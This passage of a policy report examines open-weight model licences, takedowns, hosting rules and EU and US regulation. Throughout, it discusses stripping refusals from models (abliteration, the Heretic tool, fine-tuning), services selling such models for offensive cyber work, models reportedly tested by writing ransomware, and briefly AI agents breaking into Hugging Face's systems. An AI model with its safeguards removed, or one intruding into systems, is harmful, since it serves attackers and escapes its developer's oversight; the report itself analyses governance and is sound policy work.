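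Terms can also influence people without a lawsuit. Klyman argues that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even if nobody enforces it. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law wouldn't make them. A corporate legal department may also choose to comply rather than pay for a test case.

But this influence is weakest on people who intend harm, and it can also discourage useful work. Llama's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for researchers testing how easily those measures can be removed, even though such tests produced much of the evidence about tampering. Klyman reports that over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect safety research from their usage rules.

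### Labels without licence texts

Even models under permissive licences are often published without the licence text and copyright notice that those licences require. Jewitt and colleagues traced models on Hugging Face to the datasets that went into them and the GitHub applications that used them, then looked for licence files. Of 4,077 models labelled Apache 2.0, MIT or BSD, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications.

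Well-known organisations did no better. Only seven of the 462 models and datasets from 15 major organisations had both. When a model included everything, the applications built on it kept its copyright notice in only 5.75% of cases. The researchers suggest that platform design is partly responsible, since developers on GitHub customarily add a licence file, while people on Hugging Face usually declare the licence in the model's description.

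The audit covers only models with documented training data and at least one known application, so its percentages may not hold for Hugging Face as a whole. The search also missed some files in unusual places, but too few to change the overall result.

Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they are not lawyers, warn that reuse without the licence text and notices may fall outside the licence, leaving users with no permission under copyright. For weights, this warning may be too strong. If Henderson and Lemley are right, there may be no copyright to infringe. A developer that chose the Apache label itself would also have trouble suing someone for relying on it. The missing texts would matter more for a licence with use restrictions, because users who never received the terms can plausibly say they didn't agree to them.

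### Who is bound by Inkling's terms?

Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026, with a model card that lists its licence as Apache 2.0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated the same day, adds many restrictions. It covers the weights and "any modified version", and purports to bind anyone who accesses, downloads or uses them. Prohibited uses include unlicensed professional advice, most sexually explicit content, and automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as employment and housing.

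The policy's clause on safeguards can be read as prohibiting their removal for any reason, or only when it is done in order to do something else the policy forbids. The second reading would allow a researcher to remove Inkling's refusals in order to study them.

If the policy conflicts with the terms for Tinker, Thinking Machines' hosted platform, the policy takes priority, but it doesn't mention Apache 2.0. Thinking Machines could argue that the policy and the licence are compatible, because Apache 2.0 gives permission under copyright and the policy is the user's separate promise about how to use the model. A user could reply that Apache 2.0 grants its rights irrevocably and for any purpose, and that a company that advertises this licence can't withdraw some of those rights in another document. Courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, which favours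 the user.

A commenter on the Thinking Machines Lab page on Hugging Face objected that the Apache label was misleading. They suggested that the company either mention its policy's extra terms in a NOTICE file, which Apache 2.0 allows for attributions, or choose a different licence. Under Apache 2.0, a NOTICE file is for information only and can't change the licence. Mentioning the policy there would make it harder to miss, which could help show that downloaders agreed to it, but wouldn't make it a condition of the licence.

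Someone has also posted an independent mirror, named *Inkling* like the original. Its operator imposes no restrictions beyond Apache 2.0 and states that the Thinking Machines policy is not a condition of using the copy, but leaves open whether a particular user has made a separate agreement with Thinking Machines. The operator also added the Apache licence text, because the original repository had no separate licence file then.

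NVIDIA also distributes Inkling, but under its own Open Model Agreement, with Apache 2.0 as "additional information". Its documentation lists the Thinking Machines policy only as a reference (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Person | Does the Thinking Machines policy plausibly bind them? |
|---|---|
| Tinker customer | Yes, and the company also controls the service |
| Downloader from the official page who knew of the policy | Possibly, but they can argue that Apache 2.0 allows their use |
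| Downloader from the official page who never saw it | Only if the page gave reasonable notice |
| Downloader from NVIDIA | Probably not, though NVIDIA's own terms apply |
| Downloader from the mirror | Probably not, unless they agreed to it elsewhere |
| Customer of an application built on Inkling | Not directly, but the application's own terms may include similar rules |

Unlike the people who download the copy, the mirror's operator clearly knew of the policy, so Thinking Machines could try to argue that accessing the weights amounted to agreement. But Apache 2.0 expressly allows redistribution, and the policy doesn't require people to pass it on with the weights. The company would have to show that the operator had helped someone else do something prohibited, and posting an unmodified copy of a public model is weak evidence of that.

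The policy also lets Thinking Machines change the rules at any time, and continued use counts as acceptance. This makes some sense for Tinker customers, whom the company can notify, but it is much harder to apply to someone who downloaded the weights in July and runs them offline.

Thinking Machines could remove much of the doubt for future downloads by putting its restrictions in the licence itself and making people click to accept them, as Meta does for Llama. Inkling would then no longer be under Apache 2.0, and people who already had copies could still rely on the original licence.

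## How licence terms and hosting rules have been enforced

Developers rarely go to court over how people use open weights. In the known cases, they complained publicly or sent a notice to the platform hosting the files or to the person who posted them. Platforms also remove models under their own rules, which apply regardless of the model's licence.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its first LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone shared them as a torrent, a download that passes directly between users' computers, and the link spread from the forum 4chan. On March 6 Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the model, calling them "unauthorized distribution", and Hugging Face complied, according to Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*.

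Two weeks later Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice through an agent, OpSec Online, claiming copyright in LLaMA. Meta named one repository, which held a script for downloading the weights from another site but not the weights themselves. It said that, based on a sample, most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed. GitHub took down the repository and all its copies, 403 repositories in total.

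Such notices work quickly because the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) shields a host from liability for its users' infringement if it promptly removes material that a copyright owner complains about. The sender has to identify the work and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, but swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the owner. Nobody has to decide whether copyright protects the material, so Meta could use the procedure for model weights even though Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers them.

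An uploader who disputes a takedown can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant has sued. But the uploader has to give a name and address and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court, which is a lot to ask of a hobbyist facing a company of Meta's size.

The notices made LLaMA harder to find on the two most convenient sites, but they did not affect the torrent, which had no central host to notify, or the copies people already had. Keeping the first version private mattered much less after July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses.

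### Llama and China's military

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research body, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military use. The researchers named it ChatBIT and described it in their paper as a tool for dialogue and question answering in the military field. Meta prohibited military applications in its use policy and told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised.

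Meta had an unusually clear case because the researchers had named themselves, the model and its purpose in a published paper. It responded publicly with a statement, but it had no practical way to make the researchers stop. It couldn't switch off their copy, and a US judgment would have had little effect on a military institute in Beijing. Meta also played down the harm, telling Reuters that one outdated American model was irrelevant given how much China was investing in AI.

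Days later Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. Meta could waive its own ban for users it favoured, and so decide which armed forces were allowed to use its model. In practice, its decisions affected only those that wanted its permission.

### The notice to Heretic

Heretic, a free tool written by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, produced many of the stripped models on Hugging Face. In May 2026 the project received an email from a company acting for Meta. In response, the project removed every Llama derivative from the model repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

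The project complied but issued a sarcastic statement saying that Llama ranked behind 168 other models from 23 competitors on a public leaderboard, according to AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. The project also pointed out that Meta faces lawsuits and investigations over how it created Llama.

It isn't clear which clause Meta relied on, if any. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* noted that the legal claims were not fully public and guessed that they concerned the Llama licence. The ban on removing safety measures is the obvious candidate, but the original Llama 3 policy didn't include it, so it can't easily explain why Heretic withdrew derivatives of every version. Meta could also have claimed copyright, since the Llama 3.2 licence describes the trained weights as Meta's proprietary material, or complained about the notices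 and names that the licence requires on derivative models. Heretic's decision to withdraw everything doesn't help identify Meta's claim, because a small project has good reason to remove more than a lawyer's letter demands.

The withdrawal covered only the project's own uploads. Other people had made most of the models produced with the tool, and the project couldn't delete files from their accounts. The tool also stayed up on GitHub, and days after the notice the Financial Times used it on Llama 3.3, so a removed model was easy to replace. Meta declined to comment on that test, according to The Irish Times.

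GitHub had its own grounds for leaving the tool online. It told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because that code has educational value and helps the security community. A copyright claim would also be difficult to make, since a program that edits models need not contain any part of Llama.

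The notice changed how the Heretic Project stores its work. The project set up a copy of its code on Codeberg, a German site, and later put its official releases on a network that spreads files across many computers. In a post on its plans, it gave its model storage the worst possible rating, because nearly everything was on Hugging Face and only a few people had uploaded copies to ModelScope, a Chinese platform. AI-RADAR's *Heretic Grimoire* describes a later backup system, meant to let people keep models locally in case a platform removes them. If these measures work, future notices will have less effect than this one did.

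Meta may also have fewer occasions to send one, now that it has released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0.

### Why enforcement runs through hosts

Heretic rates its own storage poorly, which is good evidence that enforcement can work at the point of hosting. Large models take up hundreds of gigabytes, and few hobbyists can afford to serve them to thousands of people. Downloaders also rely on Hugging Face to search for models, compare versions and see which ones other people use. A torrent of the same file may survive, but people have to know it exists and trust whoever made it.

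A host is also easier to deal with than its users. It has a legal address and a complaints process, and it can remove a file without knowing the uploader's real name. It can do this because it controls its servers and account holders have accepted its terms, so it needs no copyright in the model. A host can therefore remove even a model released under MIT or Apache 2.0, licences that leave the developer few grounds for complaint.

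Hugging Face used this authority in 2022, before the LLaMA leak. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, had fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board, which the model's Apache licence permitted. Hugging Face first restricted access to the result and then disabled downloads.

However, removal is slower than copying. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A host can automatically block re-uploads of an identical file by comparing digital fingerprints, but compressing a model or giving it a little extra training changes the fingerprint. To find altered copies, the host has to rely on names and descriptions, user reports, or tests of the model.

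### Hugging Face's rule on models for cyberattacks

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The developer, Z.ai, had released the original under the MIT licence, which permits modification, so the removal must have rested on Hugging Face's own terms.

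The same uploader kept several other models on the site, including an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 and another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading the GLM-5.3 model. Other accounts offered models that they also marketed for offensive security work. The creators of one, based on GLM-5.3, said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left the others.

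The company may act on complaints and have received one about the first model. Or it may read "designed to" narrowly and remove a model only when the uploader states a harmful purpose. That reading would distinguish a model with its refusals removed from one offered for harmful use. But it would let an uploader avoid removal by renaming the model, and it doesn't explain why a model advertised with a list of malware the model had written stayed up.

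A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to evade, but it would cover many more models. If Hugging Face removed every model able to build an exploit, it would have to remove the stripped copies and also Z.ai's original GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Fasano and colleagues found easy to bypass. It would also need to test thousands of uploads, whose behaviour might vary with the tools and instructions a user supplied.

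Hugging Face has its own reasons to keep capable models available to defenders. AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and its first attempt to analyse the attack, using closed models through commercial APIs, failed. In a post on the company's blog, *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) urged security teams to have an open model running on their own machines before they need it. This experience is a reason to host strong open models, and perhaps ones that will discuss real attack code without refusing, but it is a weaker reason to host models whose pages advertise ransomware.

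As a middle course, hosts could keep dual-use models but require people to identify themselves before downloading. Hugging Face already lets uploaders set conditions, as the uploader of the second GLM-5.3 copy did. Such conditions would deter some casual misuse and leave a record of who downloaded the file, but they would not stop an approved user from posting it elsewhere.

**NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face** puts enforcement of the platform's rules under a company with several interests in the outcome. NVIDIA publishes open-weight models, writes their licences and sells the chips that people use to run everyone's models. Its April 2026 licence allows users to remove safeguards, so it would be odd for its platform to treat every abliterated model as a violation. But as the owner of the main host, NVIDIA could enforce a rule against models stripped of their safeguards, including derivatives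 of its competitors' models, without having to win a copyright argument. Stokel-Walker considers the unclear policy a more serious problem since the purchase, and a larger owner with more to lose may well face more pressure to explain it.

### Models that make sexual images of real people

Image models raise a different problem, because the model's name often identifies the person harmed. A user can train a small add-on file on photographs of one person, and anyone who combines it with a general image model can make new pictures of that person. If the general model produces sexual images, the combination can produce fake ones without that person's consent.

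The largest known removal came in May 2025, when payment companies forced Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, to ban models of real people. Civitai also cited new laws. The news site 404 Media reported in July that users had since moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a site used mostly by researchers and companies. The ban removed the models from the main site where people found them, but many were available again within weeks.

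The problem persisted into June 2026, when Shakeel Hashim reported in the newsletter Transformer that Hugging Face was hosting "nudification" tools aimed at a former member of Donald Trump's cabinet and other senior US politicians.

The case for removing models built to undress a named person is much stronger than the case for removing a general model without refusals. A security researcher can give a legitimate reason for wanting a model that writes attack code, but the undressing models have no comparable use. A host can also identify them without difficult tests, since the model's name and sample pictures usually show its purpose. If Hugging Face struggles to keep these models off its site, it will have more trouble enforcing a rule that depends on guessing what a user intends to do with a hacking tool.

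The developer of the general image model has little part in this. Its licence may ban such images, but to enforce the ban the developer would have to trace each add-on to its maker and then prove a breach of contract. The person depicted may have claims under privacy law, and can complain to the host without knowing which licence applied.

### Stripped models as a paid service

Some companies sell access to models without refusals. In September 2026 the startup Abliteration AI began offering a version of GLM-5.3 that it said it had abliterated itself, meaning it had altered the weights to remove refusals. It keeps the altered weights private and runs the model for customers through an API, according to Famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). It advertises the model for offensive cyber operations and for testing organisations' defences and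 AI agents.

Z.ai's MIT licence permits this business. A company that did the same with Llama 4 would breach Meta's use policy, and Meta would have a named company to act against, one that enforcement could harm.

By hosting the model, the startup also gains the controls that Z.ai gave up. It may choose not to use them, but cloud providers, payment companies and the police can all contact the startup. A stripped model behind a paid API is therefore easier to police than the same model as a free download. Customers who dislike the supervision can still download one of the free versions.

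### Disputes over credit and ownership

Developers and users of open models have also argued over who owns a model and who deserves credit for it. Most of these disputes have ended quickly and without a lawsuit.

| Dispute | Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI and Runway, October 2022 | Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5 as leaked property. Runway, which had helped create it, said it was entitled to publish it | Stability AI withdrew the request and the model stayed up |
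| Mistral and "Miqu", January 2024 | A customer's employee leaked an older Mistral model, which appeared on Hugging Face | Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider giving credit |
| MiniCPM and Llama3-V, June 2024 | A Chinese team said that a model from a group including Stanford students was a copy of its own | The students apologised and withdrew their model |
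| Moonshot AI and Cursor, March 2026 | Users noticed that Cursor, a coding company, had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 without saying so | Cursor acknowledged the source, and Moonshot said that a commercial arrangement covered the use |

Students who released Llama3-V were accused of copying a Chinese team's model. The main evidence was that Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo slips and made mistakes similar to the Chinese model's. The Chinese team had trained its model to read these characters using data it had not published. The Cursor dispute drew attention because Kimi's licence requires very large commercial products to display the model's name.

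Nobody has counted how often developers pursue each kind of breach. GitHub publishes the copyright notices it receives, including Meta's 2023 notice, but private emails become public only if their recipients disclose them. In the public cases, developers have complained about ownership and credit at least as readily as about harm. Meta's one clear complaint about a harmful use concerned the Chinese army and led to no known legal action. Its notice to Heretic may also have been a complaint about harmful use, depending on what the notice said.

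Developers have good reasons to pursue missing credit before misuse such as fraud. A company that omits the credit is usually advertising its product, so the developer can easily find and embarrass it, and the company can fix the problem by adding a name. The developer also benefits directly from the credit. When someone uses a model for fraud, the victim bears most of the loss, and the developer may prefer not to draw attention to its model's role.

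In these disputes over harm or credit, the complainants objected to how people copied, labelled or used a model. None objected that an altered copy had stopped following its developer's behaviour specification.

### No ruling to rely on

None of these cases produced a court judgment on whether a developer can enforce a use restriction on weights. Henderson and Lemley, writing in 2024, knew of no developer that had tried. The notice procedure helps explain the lack of judgments. GitHub and Hugging Face complied with Meta's requests in 2023, and Heretic complied in 2026, so Meta got the removals without going to court.

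Developers may also prefer to leave open whether copyright covers weights. A ruling for Meta would strengthen its position against future uploaders, but a ruling that weights are outside copyright would weaken every notice that it or any other developer sends afterwards. While the question is open, a letter from a large company is often enough to get weights taken down. Uploaders would in principle benefit from settling the question, but they can rarely afford a test case.

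Companies with hosted models have had stronger grounds to sue. In December 2024 Microsoft brought a case in Virginia against people who used stolen credentials to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypass the safeguards and make harmful images. It got a court order to seize a website the group used, and two months later it named four of the defendants. Microsoft could rely on laws against breaking into computers and on its own server records as evidence. A developer whose weights are free to download has neither, because users don't need to break in and the model runs on somebody else's machine.

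Enforcement can therefore reach people who need something from others, such as a platform, a payment account, customers or a good reputation. Heretic needed Hugging Face, Cursor needed its customers' trust, and Civitai needed to take card payments. The Chinese military researchers were easy to identify but needed nothing from Meta once they had the weights. Someone who runs a stripped Llama model at home also needs nothing from Meta, and is anonymous. Meta is unlikely to learn of the breach unless the output turns up elsewhere, such as in a phishing email that investigators trace.

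## What regulators require of open-weight developers and modifiers

A law applies to anyone within a government's reach, whereas a licence binds only people who agree to it or need its permission. Legislators can impose duties on a developer before release, while it still controls the weights, and on a company that changes the model afterwards. The European Union has done both, and some developers may have to give a regulator a behaviour specification under its rules.

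### Measure 7.1 of the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. It places duties on a model's "provider", usually the developer that puts it on the EU market. Providers have extra duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those that are about as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

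Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The part on systemic risk appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 7.1, signatories must describe to the Commission's AI Office how they intend a model to operate, including its principles, how it should prioritise principles and instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt.

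Chan (2026) argues in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* that a model specification's purpose is to help the AI Office judge whether a provider's safety measures suit the model's risks. The specification should therefore include every intended behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk, in enough detail to settle the important cases. For example, a rule against helping people obtain chemical weapons should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them.

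Chan also thinks a signatory can't say it has no intentions for its model. If he is right, a signatory that has never written a specification must write one. But his reading is unofficial, and it gives little weight to clauses on tone or ordinary fairness, which seldom affect systemic risk.

Chan reads Measure 7.1 as covering the system prompts in the provider's own products, but probably not those that other companies write. The AI Office may therefore see a prompt that people who download the model never use.

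The other gap is that the weights could be public for three weeks before the regulator sees the specification. A provider normally submits its report by the time it releases the model, but it can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Until then, it needs to submit only an interim report, which explains why the provider considers the risk acceptable but doesn't have to include the specification. Measure 7.1 also doesn't require the provider to publish the specification, so deployers may never see it.

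Meta refused to sign the code, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Providers that don't sign must show compliance in another way, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's. Measure 7.1 is therefore a benchmark for them too, but not a binding rule. In July 2026 EU legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The codes have "limited legal effect", according to the preamble of the amending law (Council of the EU, 2026).

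### Safeguards that must survive fine-tuning

Measure 5.1 of the code may affect open releases more than the specification does. A signatory's safety measures must be robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, given how it plans to release the model. The signatory may proceed only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

Since no known safeguard survives determined fine-tuning, an open-weight provider can't satisfy this requirement by pointing to the model's refusals. It would have to show that the risk is acceptable even after someone removes them, which OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss were meant to check. The code also suggests filtering training data and holding back the weights at first, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3.

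Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. This commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. One company's release can therefore reduce another's security duties, much as it lowers the marginal risk of later releases.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the EU AI Act's duties unless the model has systemic risk. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) explains which duties they are exempt from.

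| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
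| Test for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model | Not required | Required |

The exemption rests partly on the idea that an open release already gives outsiders much of the information the documents would contain. Publishing weights reveals little about the training data, so the copyright duties remain. Publishing them also doesn't make a dangerous model safer, which is a good reason to exclude models with systemic risk from the exemption. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July amendments kept this exclusion.

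To qualify for the exemption, the developer must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely. The Commission says a licence fails this test if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licence does require this, so calling Llama open source is not enough to qualify it for the exemption.

The exemption allows some use restrictions. A licence may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, warns that the Commission hasn't defined which terms qualify. A ban on building weapons would probably qualify, but a ban on all legal advice is more doubtful.

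A ban on removing safeguards is riskier for the developer, because it restricts changes to the model as well as uses. The Commission describes modification as a right to alter the model without payment "or other restrictions". A developer that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to leave out such a ban. Losing the exemption would have only modest consequences, though, since it covers only documentation and the EU representative.

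### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the Commission's test, a company that changes someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a standard threshold instead.

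| Original model | Compute above which the modifier becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| Systemic risk, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| No systemic risk, trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Systemic risk, original compute unknown | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| No systemic risk, original compute unknown | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

Few people who fine-tune models come close to the threshold. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train the larger gpt-oss model, so the threshold for modifying it is roughly 700,000 hours on similar hardware. Fine-tuning it on 64 such processors for a week would take about 10,750 hours, or 0.5% of the original training. Abliteration can take even less, so someone can remove all of a model's refusals without approaching the threshold.

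The AI Office could still argue that stripping the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute the change took. The Commission calls the one-third figure only "indicative" and says its approach may change. But it adopted the figure because it didn't want every modification to create a new provider. A hobbyist who uploads a stripped model may also fall outside the Act, which covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if they are free. Abliteration AI, which sells access to its altered GLM-5.3, could not easily argue that.

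The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the model's risks. This suggests that the provider should foresee smaller, well-known changes such as abliteration. In practice, the developer has to account for copies with their safeguards removed in its risk assessment before release, and most people who make those copies have no provider duties.

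A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. A platform that only hosts the upload doesn't become the provider.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers Llama 4, released in April 2025, but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the cut-off.

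The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require safety measures and order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July amendments postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but, according to the National Law Review, left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule.

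The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions. Mätzler, who wrote *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, is a lawyer who represents such providers. More than 30 companies received requests, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

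Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded in September to the incidents involving OpenAI's agents by saying the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall can't reach open weights already on private machines, so the Commission's most useful power over open weights is to demand evidence and safety measures early, preferably before release.

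The EU AI Office needs expert staff to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### State, federal and Chinese rules

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune it, the law would apply because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The law is aimed at whoever trained the model or started its training, so it probably doesn't cover someone who makes a small change to another company's weights.

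A covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. According to the National Law Review, the report includes the release date, the kinds of output, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A statement of intended uses falls well short of a behaviour specification. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

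SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on an earlier draft, notes that the main duties were the same for open and closed developers. But some of the law's terms have less effect after an open release. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2025). One category of reportable incident covers harm from unauthorised access to weights or unauthorised changes to them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. If a developer publishes weights under Apache 2.0, access and modification are authorised, so harm caused by a copy with its safeguards removed might not fit that category, though it could fall under another.

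New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it covers powerful models without singling out open weights.

U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reports. A daily penalty puts strong pressure on a company that can end the violation by changing its service, but it would work less well when the violation consists of weights already in circulation.

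The federal government also has influence as a customer. An executive order requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful and open about ideological judgements, and agencies can ask vendors what they did to make answers accurate, as Chan explains. A contractor that builds on open weights would be responsible for the product it sells, even if someone else trained the model.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They impose duties on a company that runs an open model for Chinese users, but they don't directly regulate publishing the weights. Zhang Ying (2026), in a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, advises Chinese developers to build compliance into training and testing now that the EU has begun enforcing its AI Act.

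### Can a specification be used against its author?

If a company publishes a specification and its model harms someone by violating it, the victim might argue that the company broke a promise, or that it failed to take precautions it had itself considered necessary. Chan lists the link between adherence to a specification and liability among the questions that still need research.

US consumer law prohibits companies from misleading people about things that affect their choices. The Federal Trade Commission has used it against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A behaviour specification could also be read as a promise, because it is a public statement about how a product works. But a specification often describes a goal. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, which makes it hard to argue that the document guarantees any particular answer. A false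 claim in a model card about how often a model refuses requests would be a better basis for a case.

The US Constitution's protection of free speech may also limit what regulators can require. The government can regulate commercial speech more freely than other speech, but McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that specifications are more than commercial speech because they express a company's values and don't simply propose a sale. They think a law dictating what a specification says about honesty or whistleblowing would probably be unconstitutional, while rules about legal or medical advice have a better chance of being upheld.

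Their argument is about laws that control what a company writes, so it wouldn't necessarily protect a company that misdescribes its product. They also think the government can probably require developers to publish their specifications, since that is a factual disclosure.

Any promise in a behaviour specification for open weights is most relevant to unmodified copies. Someone who chose an abliterated model, meaning one altered to remove its refusals, can hardly claim to have relied on them. A model released under Apache 2.0 also comes without warranties, which weakens a downloader's claim but doesn't bind a third party whom the model harms.

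In a negligence case, US courts often let a victim use a company's own rules as evidence of what precautions it thought sensible, though breaking those rules isn't automatically negligent. A clause in a behaviour specification against helping with cyberattacks shows that the developer foresaw the danger. If the developer also knew that users could easily remove the model's refusals, as Thinking Machines has acknowledged for open models, a victim could argue that relying on them was careless. A developer that had tested a version with the refusals removed before release would have a much better answer to that argument.

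A developer may be at fault even if other developers do no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for lacking working weather radios, although few tugs carried them. Causation is often the developer's stronger defence, because someone else chose to remove the model's safeguards and commit the crime. The victim would then have to persuade the court that the developer should have expected this and guarded against it.

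The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, may make some claims easier. It covers software, and a court deciding whether a product is defective considers how the manufacturer presented it, which could include a published specification. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as a manufacturer, and the directive sets no compute threshold for this. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

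Liability could also discourage developers from publishing specifications. Chan warns that pressure to prove adherence might lead them to write vaguer clauses or omit those that are hard to meet, and fear of lawsuits would add to that pressure. Most open-weight developers already publish no detailed specification, so holding developers liable only for published ones would penalise the most transparent companies. Requiring developers to publish a specification would remove the advantage of not having one, but they would still have a reason to keep it vague.

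### Large firms and foreign releases

Critics of rules on open weights argue that the rules favour a few large companies, because a firm with billions in revenue can bear the cost of testing and documentation more easily than a start-up that gives its model away. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its systemic-risk duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

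A requirement for robust safeguards can also favour closed models without mentioning them, because only a company that hosts its model can use filters, monitoring and bans to comply.

Legislators have tried to limit the burden through California's revenue threshold, the EU's open-source exemption and simpler procedures for small companies. These measures help most developers of modest models, but they do less for a small company that trains a very powerful one. In that case the extra burden is easier to defend, because the weights are just as dangerous whoever releases them. The same reasoning is a poor justification for strict rules on models that would do little harm even if they never refused a request.

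Critics also say national rules will fail because people can download foreign models. If California or the EU stopped a local developer from releasing a model as capable as GLM-5.3, criminals could use that Chinese model instead, and local businesses would lose a domestic alternative.

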